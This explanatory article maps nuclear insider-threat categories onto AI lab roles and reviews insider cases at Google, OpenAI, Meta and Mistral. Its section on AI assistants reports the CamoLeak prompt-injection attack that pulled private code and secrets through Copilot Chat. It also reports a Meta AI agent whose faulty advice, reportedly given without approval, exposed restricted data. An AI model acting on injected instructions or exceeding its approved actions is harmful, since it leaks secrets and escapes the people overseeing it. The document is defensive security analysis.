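# Nuclear insider threat categories applied to the staff of AI labs

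## What are the nuclear insider categories?

Nuclear insider threat categories classify people inside a nuclear facility who might steal material, sabotage equipment or help someone else do so. They are based on conduct, and separate people who let an attacker in without noticing from those who pass on information, those who work by stealth and those who are ready to use force. The most widely applicable version comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that advises states on protecting nuclear material. United States regulations contain a simpler version.

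Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a similar problem. Their researchers, engineers, security staff and executives need access to valuable assets to do their work, and any of them could misuse that access. Nuclear security already has terms for this kind of risk. Whether they fit an AI lab depends on their exact meanings, and several are narrower or broader than they sound.

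### The design basis threat

Designers of a protection system of fences, locks, guards and alarms have to decide whom it must stop. In nuclear security, the design basis threat (DBT) is the official document describing the adversaries that a protection system must be designed and tested against. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979. The NRC describes them as a general account of the attributes of people who might attempt sabotage or theft, and revises them when the threat changes.

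The commission chooses which threats the DBT covers. In a major revision, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), it resisted calls to make plants defend against the deliberate crash of a large aircraft, or against a group of 19 attackers, the number thought to have taken part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, the commission left out aircraft because active protection against airborne threats was the responsibility of other federal organisations, including the military. The DBT also does not apply equally to every site. A rule now under consideration, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would let some stores of spent fuel outside a reactor's protected area follow lighter requirements instead of the DBT, because they carry less risk than a reactor.

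If a DBT described only outsiders, a plant could pass every test with a security design that one guard could defeat. Insiders also have advantages that even a well-equipped outsider lacks. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 implementing guide and the main source of the scheme, notes that they can choose the most vulnerable target and the best moment, and can spread a malicious act over a long time. Under the guide, each state should therefore describe any credible insider threat in its national threat assessment or DBT. Each facility's operator then adds what the national document cannot contain, such as local crime levels, nearby hostile groups, and which employees can reach the facility's systems through its computer networks.

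### Who counts as an insider

The IAEA defines an insider as a person with authorised access to nuclear material, facilities, activities or sensitive information who could commit a malicious act or make one easier. This includes loyal employees, and the IAEA's current guide uses a second term, "insider adversary", for a person who commits a malicious act knowingly and with intent. The previous edition, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2008), defined an insider as an adversary, so a loyal employee was at most a potential insider.

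Access includes entering the facility, using its computers and networks on site or remotely, and seeing sensitive information about it. Vendors, contractors, inspectors and emergency crews can be insiders, although the operator does not employ them.

Three attributes give insiders their advantage over outsiders:

- Access: what they can reach, from rooms and equipment to material and computer systems.
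- Authority: what they may do as part of their duties, and what they may order other employees to do.
- Knowledge: what they know about the facility, which can extend to ways of getting round its protection, accounting and safety systems.

One of these attributes can be enough. The guide gives the example of a manager at headquarters who has limited physical access to the plant but can issue a counterfeit delivery order to an outside location. In 2008 the IAEA used the same manager as an example of someone with no access, whom an assessor could instead treat as an outsider. In the 2020 text, the manager is an insider who lacks one attribute. That better describes large organisations, where people can authorise the movement of things they never handle. An insider may also pretend to have authority or knowledge.

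The guide lists the motives as money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion, alone or in combination. An insider may develop a motive independently, or an outside adversary may recruit someone for their access, authority or knowledge. Motive does not determine the insider's category, since a blackmailed employee might hand over a document or disable an alarm.

### The categories

The IAEA first separates the unwitting insider from the insider adversary, and then divides insider adversaries by how far they are willing to go.

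| Category | Conduct | Attitude to being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting insider | Has no harmful intent; an adversary exploits the person without the person noticing, for example through a malicious link in an email | None, because the person is unaware of helping |
| Passive insider | Supplies information for someone else's malicious act and takes no other part | Would likely stop if identification were highly probable |
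| Active non-violent insider | Carries out or helps an act by stealth or deceit, and may also supply information | Might risk detection, but would likely stop if identification were highly probable |
| Active violent insider | Does the same, and is also willing to use physical force against people | The guide gives no stopping point |

The last column depends on the difference between detecting an act, as when an alarm sounds or the stock comes up short, and identifying who did it. A thief who expects the loss to be noticed may still go ahead if forty colleagues could equally have caused it. A weekly stock count reveals a loss, but a camera over the storeroom door can show who caused it. The guide says only that such insiders would "likely" stop, so this is a planning assumption about human behaviour. It would be unwise to rely on it for an insider who is desperate or who expects to leave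 the country before anyone investigates.

The violent insider category changed most between the two editions. The IAEA's 2008 edition divided violent insiders into rational and irrational, and warned that they may use force whether or not it improves their chances. The 2020 edition drops this distinction and adds that a non-violent insider adversary may become violent as circumstances change. A category therefore describes what a person is doing, or is prepared to do, at a given time. For example, an employee might at first only answer an outsider's questions and later let them in.

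Insider adversaries can act alone or in collusion, which means cooperating for a malicious purpose with another insider adversary or with someone outside. A passive insider by definition needs a partner, because the information they provide helps someone else commit the act, while an active insider may work alone or with others. Designers consider collusion separately because two insiders can defeat safeguards that would stop either one alone.

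The guide also distinguishes between abrupt and protracted theft. Abrupt theft takes the target, or a significant quantity of it, in a single act. Protracted theft is the repeated removal of quantities that may be small, from one or more places. This appeals to thieves because each removal can stay below the level that measuring systems detect. An insider can also combine the two by accumulating material at a hidden spot inside the facility and later taking it all out at once. Small amounts also matter because guards and locks are lighter around less dangerous categories of material, and enough of a lower category can add up to the equivalent of a higher one.

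### The wording of the US rule

The American rule is much shorter. The eCFR's *Purpose and scope* (section 73.1 of title 10 in the government's online edition of federal regulations, current to 16 July 2026) contains two DBTs, one for radiological sabotage and one for the theft or diversion of nuclear material that could be used in a weapon. Both describe a trained assault force whose members are "willing to kill or be killed" and who have knowledgeable inside assistance, which may be active, passive or both. The rule's examples of active assistance are helping the attackers enter and leave, disabling alarms and communications, and taking part in a violent attack. Its example of passive assistance is providing information.

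"Passive" thus means much the same in the US rule as in the IAEA's categories, but "active" does not. Under the US rule, a guard who silences an alarm and a guard who joins in the shooting both give active assistance, whereas the IAEA puts them in different categories. The rule also lists inside help among the resources of an outside force, along with its weapons and vehicles. An insider acting without such a force comes under a separate entry, "An internal threat", which the section does not define. The section also doesn't mention unwitting insiders, although it has a separate entry for cyber attacks, and the IAEA's own example of an unwitting insider involves a cyber attack.

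This vocabulary is workable for guarding a plant against an armed raid, but it is of little use for describing an employee who steals quietly and alone. The NRC's pending reform seems unlikely to help. It would replace many detailed requirements with performance criteria, and would require "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of the "high assurance" now required, phrases the commission has regarded as equivalent since 2016. Reactor operators would still have to defend against the threat of sabotage "as stated in § 73.1".

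### Three nuclear cases

Leonid Smirnov was a chemical engineer who had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow. He weighed, accounted for and handed out highly enriched uranium to research teams, so he had access, authority and knowledge. After the Soviet Union collapsed, inflation reduced the value of his wages. According to PBS Frontline's interview page *Yuri Smirnov*, whose heading gets his first name wrong, he took 50 to 70 grams at a time from May to September 1992 while his colleagues were out smoking. *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, an analysis Camp wrote at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, counts 25 to 30 thefts totalling nearly 1.5 kilograms, which Smirnov kept in a lead container on his balcony. Potter and Sokova (2002) give the same quantity and put the enrichment at 90 per cent.

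The plant did not notice the theft. Some uranium always stays behind in pipes and ducts, so accountants at such facilities expect the closing stock to fall a little short of the opening stock, and they write off the difference up to a limit. At Luch, as Camp explains, the limit was unusually high, at 3 per cent of the facility's material, and Smirnov took about 1 per cent. There were no radiation monitors at the exits, and he worked with the uranium alone. Police found it on him during an unrelated encounter. He told investigators that he had wanted a new stove and refrigerator. In the IAEA's terms, he was an active non-violent insider, acting without a partner, for money, by protracted theft.

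The second case is sabotage. On 5 August 2014, somebody at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium opened a valve by hand and drained the steam turbine's lubricating oil, in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The reactor shut down automatically. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. Within days, World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported that the Belgian safety regulators suspected a deliberate act by a worker. The reactor restarted on 19 December. VRT NWS put the repair bill at 30 million euros that year, but The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* later put it at more than 100 million.

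The sabotage at Doel was detected immediately, but the saboteur was never identified. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reported that the investigating magistrate closed the inquiry after seven years without charging anyone, and left federal prosecutors to decide whether the objections raised against certain people justified sending the case to court. In *Doel 4*, the operator, Electrabel, regretted that the investigation had not identified the person responsible. Investigators were sure that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, but no cameras covered the valve and the badge system was poor. The plant began requiring at least two people to enter strategic areas together only after the sabotage. The saboteur acted as the IAEA expects an active non-violent insider to act, accepting certain detection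 in a place where identification was improbable.

Collusion is easier to see in a theft of naval reactor fuel in Russia on the night of 29 July 1993. Thieves broke into a storehouse, took two fuel rods and cut from them a section containing 1.8 kilograms of uranium at 36 per cent enrichment. The military prosecutor who investigated the case told PBS that the theft depended on the complicity of the guard at the alarm post. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* describes what appears to be the same theft, at the naval base of Andreeva Guba, and reports that two naval servicemen were arrested before they could smuggle the uranium abroad. The guard did not have to touch any fuel, and the IAEA gives ignoring an alarm as an example of active non-violent conduct.

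### Conduct and jobs

A person's job does not show which insider category he will fall into. The Doel saboteur can be categorised although nobody knows who he was or what his job was. Someone who knew only that Smirnov's job was weighing uranium could not have said what kind of insider he would become, or whether he would become an insider adversary at all. He might have described the accounting system to a buyer, which would have made him passive, or clicked on the wrong link in a later decade, which would have made him unwitting. The IAEA made the point in 2008 with a list of positions that an insider may hold, which ranges from clerks and security guards to senior managers and the designers of the protection system.

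A job determines what its holder can access, what orders they can give and what they know, which limits the kinds of conduct open to them. A guard at an alarm post can ignore an alarm, and an accountant without a key to the store cannot carry uranium out of it. So a role can only be matched to the kinds of conduct it makes possible. It would be a mistake to call the guard "an active insider" because of his post, or to treat such a match as an estimate of who is likely to betray an employer.

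### What an AI lab has to protect

What an insider can do also depends on what there is to steal or damage. The IAEA has operators begin by listing targets, which may include nuclear material, equipment, information and systems, and it notes that sensitive information can itself be stolen. At an AI lab, most of the targets are information. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Algorithmic insights, or algorithmic secrets, are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, and a person can memorize some of them. The code includes the software that the lab uses to train and run its models. Training runs are the long computations that produce the weights, and an insider could sabotage one as well as steal from it. Security systems, such as access controls and activity logs, are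 also targets. They correspond to what the IAEA calls assets critical for the protection of other targets, because an insider who gets past them or switches them off can reach everything else on the list.

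## How do knowledge, access and authority describe jobs at an AI lab?

Access, authority and knowledge, the three attributes that give insiders their advantage, can also describe a job. An assessor lists how much of each the job provides, then works out which kinds of insider conduct they make possible. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) publishes guidance for assessing insider risk role by role. The guidance defines a threat as a hostile actor's intent and capability. A job profile covers only capability, so an honest researcher and a dishonest one with the same permissions have the same profile.

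The IAEA recommends limiting knowledge, access and authority to reduce the opportunities for malicious acts. Keeping the three separate is useful in practice because some are easier to limit than others. A lab can't make a researcher forget a training method, but it can close an account or withdraw someone's right to approve changes.

### The attributes at an AI lab

Access at an AI lab mostly means access to stored weights, source code, internal documents, chat channels and clusters, which are the large groups of connected computers that train and run models. It also includes access to the rooms where people discuss these things or have them on screen. An employee who sends questions to a model through an internal tool uses the weights without opening the file, and may not be able to copy it. RAND (2024) notes in a report on securing model weights that most uses do not require flexible read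 access to the full weights, so a lab can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying.

Remote access is harder to restrict at an AI lab than at a nuclear plant, where the IAEA says the operator should not permit it for critical systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that drew on 20 experts, notes that AI research can take place in homes, coworking spaces and conference venues. It describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last, and bans remote work on algorithmic insights only at the highest. Access for many lab employees therefore includes whatever they can open on a laptop at home.

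Authority includes approving a code change, deploying a model, granting permissions and telling other people what to do. Labs split some of this authority between people. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, a set of safeguards for its more capable models, Anthropic lists two-party authorisation and change management among its security measures. In its announcement of ASL-3, the company describes more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights. An engineer under such a rule needs a second person's authorisation to act.

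Knowledge covers how to train models, where the valuable assets are and how the company defends them. A training method is valuable in itself, unlike the location of stored uranium, which only helps a thief who can then go and get it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and some of the most important insights are short enough to explain in an ordinary conversation.

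### What each group usually holds

Researchers know the most about training methods, because their job is to invent and test them. RAND lists researchers looking for model improvements among the many people who need to know a model's architecture, which is its structure before training. Researchers usually have access to code, experimental results and computing time, though they may not need to copy the weights of the largest models. Most have little formal authority outside their own projects. Senior researchers have more, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a senior member of the research team as their example of an insider with significant access to sensitive resources.

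Infrastructure and platform engineers run the clusters, the storage and the systems that put models into service. They need administrative rights to keep these working, which probably gives them the widest technical access in the company and a good idea of where everything is. They can often approve changes or grant permissions within their own systems. They also know more about the models than their job titles suggest. RAND includes engineers who optimise efficiency among the people who need architecture details, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that labs can't put many techniques into practice without sharing them with engineers and IT staff.

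Security staff know how the company monitors everyone else. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to develop and tune the rules that detect insider threats, from abuse of access to theft of intellectual property, and to support investigations with human resources and legal staff. It has also advertised for an investigator able to analyse physical access records, device logs, shipping records and communications metadata. People in these jobs can see much of what their colleagues do and know which behaviour raises an alert. Whether they can also read training code or weights depends on how the lab has set up their tools.

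Executives have the most authority but often little technical access, since they seldom need an account on a training cluster. They direct staff, approve partnerships and can press for exceptions. Executives also learn technical secrets without seeking them, because researchers report to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention leadership slideshows as one place where an algorithmic insight may be found.

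Product and support staff work with finished models and with customers. They need release plans, customer information and some internal tools, but seldom the weights or the full training code. They can still learn information the company withholds from the public. In its sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic states that it gave the passages removed from the public version to an internal testing team and to its technical employees "more broadly", a group that presumably includes engineers on product teams.

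Much of this is inference from the work each group does. A job advertisement describes the tasks of the job, but may not mention the permissions that come with them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has about two pages on weight security, and Anthropic withheld another appendix entirely. Labs do not appear to publish how many people can read the full weights, who can approve an exception, or how often anyone does so. They have good reason to keep this private, since a foreign intelligence service could use a list of the people with access to choose whom to recruit.

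### Scoring the roles

The scores below are the author's illustration for an imagined lab with ordinary controls. A score of 0 means a person has no more of the attribute than a member of the public, and a 1 means they have as much as most employees. A 2 means they have substantial knowledge, access or authority in one valuable area, and a 3 means it extends to the company's most valuable assets or the controls around them.

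The scores show which of the IAEA's insider categories a person could fit. Anyone who scores at least 1 for access or knowledge could be a passive insider, because they have something to tell an adversary. Someone who scores 2 or more for access or authority could take active, non-violent action against a valuable target. Someone who scores 1 could take smaller actions of that kind, such as letting someone into the building.

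| Role | Access | Authority | Knowledge | Conduct the profile allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 2 | 1 | 3 | Passive, with very valuable information; active non-violent within their own projects |
| Infrastructure or platform engineer | 3 | 2 | 2 | Passive; active non-violent against the most valuable assets |
| Security staff | 2 | 2 | 3 | Passive, especially about defences; active non-violent against the controls |
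| Executive | 1 | 3 | 2 | Passive; active non-violent, using other people's access |
| Product or support staff | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passive, with limited information; active non-violent on a small scale |

The table leaves out the unwitting and violent categories because the scores do not distinguish between roles for either one. Any employee could be an unwitting insider, since an adversary can exploit even an ordinary account. Violence depends on willingness to use force and on being near the people concerned, and the scores measure neither.

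The IAEA's headquarters manager with the counterfeit delivery order might score 1 for access, 3 for authority and 1 for knowledge. An assessor who looked only at access would rank him with the support staff. His counterpart at an AI lab is an executive who cannot open the store of model weights but can approve sending a copy to an outside partner. An engineer who sends the copy in good faith is an unwitting insider. Two-party authorisation may not prevent this, because the second person may also believe the order is genuine.

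Adding up the scores would be a mistake for the same reason. The manager's total is 5, but an employee with 2 for access, 2 for authority and 1 for knowledge has the same total and might be unable to get anything valuable out of the company. A role's highest score is usually more informative than its total, and its low scores indicate what the person would need from somebody else.

### Substitution between attributes

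An insider who lacks knowledge, access or authority can often make up for it with one of the others. A person with authority over permissions can grant themselves access, and a person with access can gain knowledge by reading documents. RAND notes that an attacker with access to the weights might also be able to infer the model's architecture from their structure. A person who knows of a weak control can exploit it to gain access. A person without authority can pretend to have it, which can be enough if colleagues do not check.

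An assessor should therefore score the access people can get as well as the access they already have. An engineer whose account has no access to the weights, but who can change that account's permissions without anyone's approval, should score 3 for access. Anthropic's policy uses a similar idea to separate basic from sophisticated insiders. As quoted in the critical post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the sophisticated group includes both people with permanent access to systems that process model weights and people who can request time-limited access.

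### What job titles hide

Two people with the same title can differ greatly in knowledge, access and authority. An example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrates this, although they did not intend it as a test of job titles. Their invented researcher, Dr. Chen, works on training data and needs to know how a colleague's training recipe depends on the data. At a company with no separation between teams, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At the lowest protection level, which has standard security, she reads the recipe in the other team's repository, which any authenticated employee can open. At the second level, her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares only a summary. At the third, someone cleared for the recipe prepares a sanitised summary and sends it through a logged channel.

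Dr. Chen's title and task would stay the same, but her score for knowledge of the recipe would fall from 3 to perhaps 1. Scores therefore apply to a role at a particular company under particular rules. For the most sensitive positions, it would be safer to score the individual's actual permissions and use the job title only as a first guess.

Even a list of permissions can be wrong about what people can reach. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026 through an outside tip. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which produce and check training material, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which they could reach for about two weeks.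 Nobody took model weights. The contractors' listed permissions would have given them an access score of 1, which was too low for those two weeks.

Access also changes over a career, as people change teams, help with emergencies and receive permissions that nobody later removes. A profile drawn up at hiring would miss any access gained later, which matters because insiders often decide to act after they have joined. According to NPSA, a British study from 2013 found that 76 per cent of insider cases were self-initiated, while 6 per cent involved deliberate infiltration. The study predates the frontier labs, so the percentages may not apply to them.

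Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend granting privileged access only when a task needs it, so that old permissions don't pile up. At a higher level of protection, they also recommend mandatory holidays and rotating people through sensitive roles, because a replacement may notice misuse. But rotation raises more people's knowledge scores, since each new person in the role learns something about a sensitive system and keeps that knowledge after moving on.

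### AI assistants

AI coding assistants can widen staff access without anyone changing a permission. If a lab trains an assistant on its whole codebase, or lets the assistant search it all, the suggestions may contain code from projects that the user is not allowed to open. A product engineer rated 1 for access might receive parts of a restricted training method while asking for help with something else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security practitioners at frontier AI companies see this as a growing concern.

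An outsider can also exploit an assistant's access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers demonstrated in GitHub's Copilot Chat in 2025. The researchers used prompt injection, planting instructions in material that the assistant processes, to extract source code and secrets from private repositories. A developer whose assistant leaked code this way would be an unwitting insider.

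A lab could limit an assistant's searches to files that the user is allowed to open. That would not help if the assistant had already been trained on restricted code, which is why the RAND framework also calls for control over the use of algorithmic insights in training. At its fourth level, the framework bans assistants that communicate with outside vendors, but an in-house assistant could comply with that ban and still show restricted code to an employee who is not authorized to see it. Until a lab controls both the assistant's searches and its training data, an assessor should count whatever the assistant can retrieve as part of the user's access.

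An incident at Meta shows another way AI advice can widen access. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that an engineer followed faulty guidance from an internal AI agent and, for about two hours, exposed a large volume of company and user data to many employees whose roles did not allow them to see it. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) also describes the exposure and adds that the agent acted without approval, although this detail comes from an AI-generated summary.

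### Other definitions of an insider

The Meta engineer was an insider who made a mistake, and he does not fit the IAEA's categories. He had no apparent malicious intent, so he was not an insider adversary, and no adversary was exploiting him, so he was not an unwitting insider. Other definitions give such mistakes more prominence.

Since May 2023, NPSA has defined an insider as any person who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. Its earlier definition covered only people who exploited, or intended to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. NPSA now calls an insider who intends to cause harm, or is likely to, an "insider threat", and calls harmful or potentially harmful activity an "insider event", whether or not it was intentional. NPSA said it made the change because its research indicated that people with legitimate access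 can cause harm unintentionally, because most definitions in the literature concerned access and left out malice, and because its old wording did not separate the whole workforce from the few who become a threat.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security and AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) object that under the new wording "literally everyone is an 'insider'". They keep a narrower definition, a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and extend it to AI systems. This definition is closer to everyday usage and keeps attention on the few people who pose a heightened risk. But it is much less useful for describing jobs, because an assessor would have to know who was going to betray the company before deciding whose access to examine.

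American industry had already moved towards a broader definition. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA, 2015) defined an insider threat as one posed by a person who has, or once had, authorised access and who breaks the law or policy, knowingly or not. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a narrower term, "malicious insider activity", for the actions of people, including contractors, who exploit legitimate access for unauthorised purposes.

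For scoring roles, the most important difference between the IAEA's and NPSA's definitions of an insider is whether they include people whose access has ended. A researcher who resigned last month might score 0 for access, 0 for authority and 3 for knowledge, because she could still explain the training method to a competitor. She is still an insider under NPSA's definition, but not on a plain reading of the IAEA's, which requires authorised access.

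## What have insiders at AI companies done so far?

Few insider cases at AI companies are public, and most of the detail comes from two criminal cases in the United States. In one, a jury convicted a Google engineer who had copied confidential files for almost a year. In the other, a former OpenAI engineer awaits trial over a recording device in a meeting room. Model weights have also leaked after Meta and the French company Mistral shared them with outsiders.

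### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on infrastructure. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that he developed software for the supercomputing data centres where the company trains AI models. He began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023, according to the original indictment, as reported by NDTV Profit.

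Ding's files described the computers that produce AI models, not the models themselves. They covered Tensor Processing Units (chips that Google designs for AI), a custom networking component, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer. The files could have helped a company build the means to train many models, whereas stolen model weights would have let it run only one. The company would still have needed the chips, data and staff.

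Prosecutors accused Ding of taking more than 500 files in the 2024 indictment and more than 1,000 in a second indictment in February 2025. At the trial, they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages, which does not conflict with the 1,000 files because pages and files are different units. Mint, however, gives 500 files as the figure from the trial as well. If Ding spread 1,000 files evenly over the period, he took about 20 a week, which may not look unusual for an engineer who works with such documents every day. ABC News reports that he also passed the contents through another application before uploading them, which prosecutors described as a way to avoid being caught.

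Around June 2022, within weeks of the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer at an early-stage Chinese company. Mint identifies the company as Rongshu and reports that he was joining its investor meetings by about December. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. A Zhisuan document referred to his experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company.

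Google seems to have missed the uploads as they happened. In December 2023, seven months after they ended, the company received an alert about some files, and an internal investigator questioned Ding. According to ABC News, he allegedly replied that he had uploaded them as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms* reports instead that Google uncovered the uploads after learning that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Both accounts can be right if the alert concerned only a few recent files and Google looked further back after learning about the conference.

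Someone else scanned Ding's badge for him, which prosecutors said was meant to make it look as though he was working from his office. ABC News describes a fellow employee who scanned it at a Google building three times, and Mint describes an intern who used it several times while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan. The helper needed no access to secret files and may have known nothing about them. A helper who thought the scans were a harmless favour would be an unwitting insider in the IAEA's terms. A helper who knew about the trip but not the theft would be harder to classify, because that person would have knowingly deceived Google without realising that this helped conceal the theft.

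FBI agents searched Ding's home in January 2024 and arrested him in March. A grand jury first charged him with four counts of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A second indictment expanded the case, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

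Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026. They required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria ruled that the evidence for this was insufficient. The trade secret convictions stood. Chhabria's order concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was taking the files. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only in late 2023, which may explain why the application was not enough to uphold the espionage convictions.

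On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and said that a sentence without prison would not deter others. The following month, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States had sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

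Ding still counts as an active non-violent insider after the August ruling, because the IAEA's categories depend on what an insider does, whereas economic espionage depends on whom the thief intends to benefit. The ruling matters more to a lab deciding which adversaries to plan for. Until August, the case seemed to prove that an insider had knowingly stolen AI technology for a foreign state, but it now proves only that an engineer stole it for companies, including his own.

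Ding's theft also took place over a long period, like Smirnov's removal of uranium at Luch. Smirnov's theft reduced the uranium stock, but Google still had every file Ding copied, so no inventory could have shown a loss. Google could only have noticed the copying or what Ding did with the files afterward.

It is less clear whether he had help with the theft. He copied the files himself, and a job offer from Rongshu does not show that anyone there asked for them. The sanctions suggest that the US government thinks others were also responsible, but it can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury.

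### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the internet forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. The leaker has never been publicly identified. People with authorised access included Meta's staff and the approved applicants. The leak came just after Meta began sending out the weights, which suggests that the leaker was an approved applicant rather than an employee, but doesn't prove it.

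More is known about the Mistral leak. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and other users noticed that its answers closely resembled Mistral's. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. He blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access, rather than anyone at Mistral. He also said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a leaked file to its recipient.

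Whether these were insider cases depends on the definition. The IAEA's definition covers both a university researcher with a licence and a customer's engineer. Their scores would be unusual among the job roles, with 3 for access because they held complete weights, 0 for authority and perhaps 1 for knowledge. Meta and Mistral relied on a licence or a contract to control what such people did next. Neither company could monitor their computers or see whom they talked to.

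The category is less obvious, but "active non-violent" describes the leakers better than "passive". Although weights are information, publishing them was itself the unauthorised act, and it needed nobody else to complete it. The weights were taken abruptly, in a single act.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks did less damage than the phrase "leaked model weights" suggests. Meta had intended LLaMA for wide use in research, and in July 2023 it publicly released the weights of its successor, Llama 2. The leaked Mistral model was already old. Neither leak shows that an insider could take the weights of a closely guarded frontier model from the company that trained it.

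### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as an engineer on the product team, and Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* as an engineering lead. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has not yet been tried.

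OpenAI's security team found the recording device on 30 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Someone had wrapped the thumb-sized device in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, which they used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the room.

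OpenAI called the device "sophisticated" and said it had advanced encryption and audio monitoring. Prosecutors identified it as a small microcontroller sold on Amazon for $24. Both descriptions can be true, because cheap hardware can run elaborate software. Prosecutors allege that someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask about building and concealing such a recorder. They also allege that he used a productivity tool to find out where OpenAI's leaders met.

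The evidence that he put the device there is indirect. The room had no camera then, but other cameras in the office recorded him nearby almost a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. After finding the device, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says it recorded him entering and checking behind the television. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* includes an image from 5 October with a caption that describes him planting the device, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier, so the image more likely shows the later visit. Staff also found an unattended bag that held his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

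OpenAI fired Alfozan, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. The company said it had "no indications" at that time that he had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. It did not mention conversations, the subject of the charge. OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from the memory card in the device, but by late November prosecutors said they had found 540 recordings elsewhere, on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

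Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* adds that the OpenAI recordings came from throughout September. Prosecutors said Alfozan had uploaded some to Dropbox, a file storage service, and that his phone held images of a partnership document marked "confidential". The Justice Department says the device was installed around 28 September, so it cannot have made the recordings from earlier in the month. Those could have come from a second hidden device, or from meetings Alfozan attended as part of his job. Recording those meetings could still have broken the rules, but he would have needed no special access.

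Prosecutors have changed how serious they say the case is. At first they emphasised the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and on 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said the engineer's computer contained trade secret material. An employee can possess such material without stealing it, so the last two statements do not necessarily conflict.

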